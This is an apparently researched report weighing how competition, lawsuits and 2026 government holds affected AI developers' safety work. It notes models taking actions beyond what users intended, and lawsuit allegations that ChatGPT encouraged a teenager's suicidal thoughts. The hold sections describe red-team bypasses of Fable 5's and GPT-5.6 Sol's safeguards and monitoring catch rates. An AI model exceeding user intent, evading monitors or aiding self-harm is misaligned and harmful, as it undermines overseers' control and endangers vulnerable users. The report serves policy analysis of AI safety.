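AI experts expect competition to make companies careless. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks, and the experts rated competitive dynamics among the five most severe. On average, they gave these dynamics a 16.6 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carried on as usual. These ratings are informed opinion and don't show how often competition has changed a company's behaviour.

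In the best-known report of shortened testing, the Financial Times said in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test its newest models for dangerous abilities, compared with about six months for GPT-4. The newspaper's sources blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. Automated tests can do a lot of work in a few days, so the quality of testing may have fallen much less than the time spent on it.

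The same month, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities. The new version allows OpenAI to adjust its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to check first that it would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. The clause shows that OpenAI thinks a competitor's behaviour could justify weaker requirements, but it isn't evidence that the company has weakened any. Anthropic also cited its competitors when it dropped its pledge to pause.

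In a less serious case, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025 but did not publish its safety documentation until 22 days later. Outsiders had to wait for the test results, but Google said it had tested the model before release, so it may not have done any less testing.

These cases all involve general competition. The clearest reaction to being overtaken came after Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. In early December, Sam Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI and told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. OpenAI postponed work on advertising, shopping agents and health agents, and released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. Press accounts of Altman's memo described delays to other products but no cuts to safety tests. A company in a hurry may be able to cut other projects before it cuts safety testing.

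### Models held back despite rivals

Developers have also delayed models for safety reasons while competitors kept releasing theirs. On 11 July 2025 Altman postponed OpenAI's first open-weight language model in years, saying the company needed time for more safety tests. Moonshot released its own open-weight model, Kimi K2, the same day. OpenAI released its model 25 days later. It also published a study in which its researchers had trained the model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to find out what an attacker might achieve.

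OpenAI had a special reason for caution, because a company can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. OpenAI may also have wanted to improve the model after seeing Kimi K2. But the delay shows that a rival's launch doesn't always make a developer rush.

Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026 because of its hacking abilities. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 two weeks later, but Anthropic waited until 9 June to publicly release Fable 5, a safeguarded version of its next Mythos model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company moved staff from other teams in the month before that launch, doubling the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards.

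Of all these cases, this is the clearest increase in safety effort, and it came before the government restricted either model. Anthropic considered Mythos 5 better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, so it may have been using part of its lead to improve safety, as Carlsmith hopes leading developers will. The government may also have influenced the decision. Anthropic had been working with officials for weeks on what became the June executive order and had good reason to expect close attention to its next launch.

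### Changes after suits over young users

Lawsuits over harm to children have led to quick and specific changes. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine allege that ChatGPT encouraged their 16-year-old son's suicidal thoughts and gave him information about methods.

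| Date | Lawsuit | What the company did next |
|---|---|---|
| 22 Oct 2024 | Garcia sues Character.AI | Within a day, announces stricter filters for minors and a notice after an hour of use |
| 9 Dec 2024 | Two Texas families sue Character.AI | 12 Dec: announces a separate model for teenagers and plans for parental controls |
| 26 Aug 2025 | The Raines sue OpenAI | Same day: admits that safeguards can weaken in long conversations; 29 Sep: launches parental controls |
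| 16 Sep 2025 | More families sue Character.AI | 29 Oct: announces that it will end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 Nov |

Neither company could have built new safeguards within a day of being sued, so some of the work must have begun earlier. OpenAI had announced break reminders three weeks before the Raines sued. Government pressure was growing too. The US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025, and California passed a law on them in October. Character.AI cited questions from regulators when it ended open-ended chats for minors.

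Still, the companies repeatedly announced changes soon after being sued, and the changes addressed the harms the families described. Ending open-ended chats was also expensive for Character.AI, because it gave up its main product for a group of users. These cases support the deterrence argument better than the copyright settlements do, because the families sued over product safety.

The suits have not produced steady improvement in OpenAI's models. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 answered difficult prompts about self-harm acceptably 92.6 percent of the time. The score rose to 98.7 percent for GPT-5.4, fell to 91.7 for GPT-5.5 and rose to 94.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests leave out ChatGPT's filters, so users may have been better protected than these scores suggest.

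In August 2026, OpenAI published its first evaluations designed specifically for users under 18. Florida had sued the company two months earlier and the Raines almost a year earlier, so the evaluations are hard to attribute to either suit.

The Raines' complaint also alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety tests for GPT-4o into one week to launch the day before a Google event in May 2024. OpenAI has denied cutting corners. If a jury believed the family and awarded large damages, rushing tests to beat a rival would become more expensive for every developer.

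None of the protections in the table would stop a model from helping to design a weapon or breaking into a computer network. They could take staff away from work on preventing those harms, though companies don't publish how they divide their safety budgets. The conditions that the attorneys general placed on OpenAI's restructuring address dangerous models more directly, but they did not come from a suit by injured users.

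### What the June 2026 holds produced

The government's holds were about hacking, which is much closer to catastrophic risk. Both developers made fixes while they waited, but they had already done most of their safety work.

The government restricted Fable 5 after Amazon researchers found a way around its safeguards. Their method got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. During the restriction, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that watches for dangerous requests. It blocked Amazon's method more than 99 percent of the time.

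Tom's Hardware describes the fix as a single safety filter aimed at one technique. The new filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often, which makes the model less helpful to users. Anthropic's findings agree with Alex Stamos's review, so the 18 days without Fable 5 probably added very little safety. The directive may also have hindered safety work, because it barred Anthropic's own non-citizen staff from using the two models.

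The hold's larger effect may be on later models. When the government lifted the restrictions, Anthropic promised officials earlier access to its most capable models, staff to work alongside government testers, and computing power for their research. It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating the severity of methods that bypass a model's safeguards. These promises are voluntary, and some extend cooperation that began nearly two years earlier.

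GPT-5.6 Sol allows a closer comparison because OpenAI published safety documents at the start and end of the hold. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the government cleared a broad launch after more testing by CAISI. OpenAI released the model on 9 July, after the public had waited 13 days, far less than the 88-day maximum. The table compares OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) with the later document.

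| Safety work or result | 26 June | 9 July |
|---|---|---|
| Automated search for ways around the safeguards | Over 700,000 GPU hours | Same figure |
| Private outside testers | No results published | Four organisations had tested for over a month; OpenAI had addressed all their findings |
| UK AISI's tests of the safeguards | No results published | Found ways around them in every round; OpenAI had worked to fix those reported |
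| Share of risky hacking cases that the monitoring system caught | 81.6% | 80.6% |
| Actions beyond what the user intended | More common than with GPT-5.5, but rare | Same finding |

The outside testers started on 3 June, 23 days before the preview began. The hold gave OpenAI 13 more days to respond to what the testers and UK AISI found. By July OpenAI was also using stricter settings, which it said blocked about ten times as much potentially harmful hacking activity as the settings on earlier models.

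The safeguards still had serious weaknesses. UK AISI often needed only hours to find a way to bypass them that worked across many kinds of hacking request, and it expected further testing to find similar methods. However, its testers had information about the safeguards that ordinary attackers would lack.

It is also unclear how much of this testing the government caused. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* describes several weeks of work on the safeguards before the preview. On the day the preview began, Fortune (2026) reported that people would spend two more weeks testing the model before launch, almost exactly as long as the hold lasted. OpenAI might have planned those two weeks anyway or added them because it had to wait.

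Most of the new work dealt with people misusing the model. The model's tendency to exceed its instructions, which is closer to the worry about AI systems escaping control, looked the same in both documents. Two weeks was probably too short to retrain the model and retest it. The holds allowed time for some testing and repairs, but they are weak evidence that a delay of a few weeks helps with the harder problem of making a model pursue the right goals.

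### Which effect has better evidence

The evidence that liability increases efforts to protect ordinary users is stronger than the evidence that competition reduces them. Character.AI and OpenAI repeatedly announced safety changes within days or weeks of lawsuits involving young people. Some of those changes were already under way, but the suits probably affected their timing or scale.

For catastrophic risk, the evidence that competition weakens safety effort is better, though still thin. It consists mainly of the Financial Times report on OpenAI's testing and the policies in which OpenAI and Anthropic made some precautions depend on what rivals do. No damages suit has visibly led a frontier developer to do more work on catastrophic risk. The June holds did, but they came from government officials and had nothing to do with liability.
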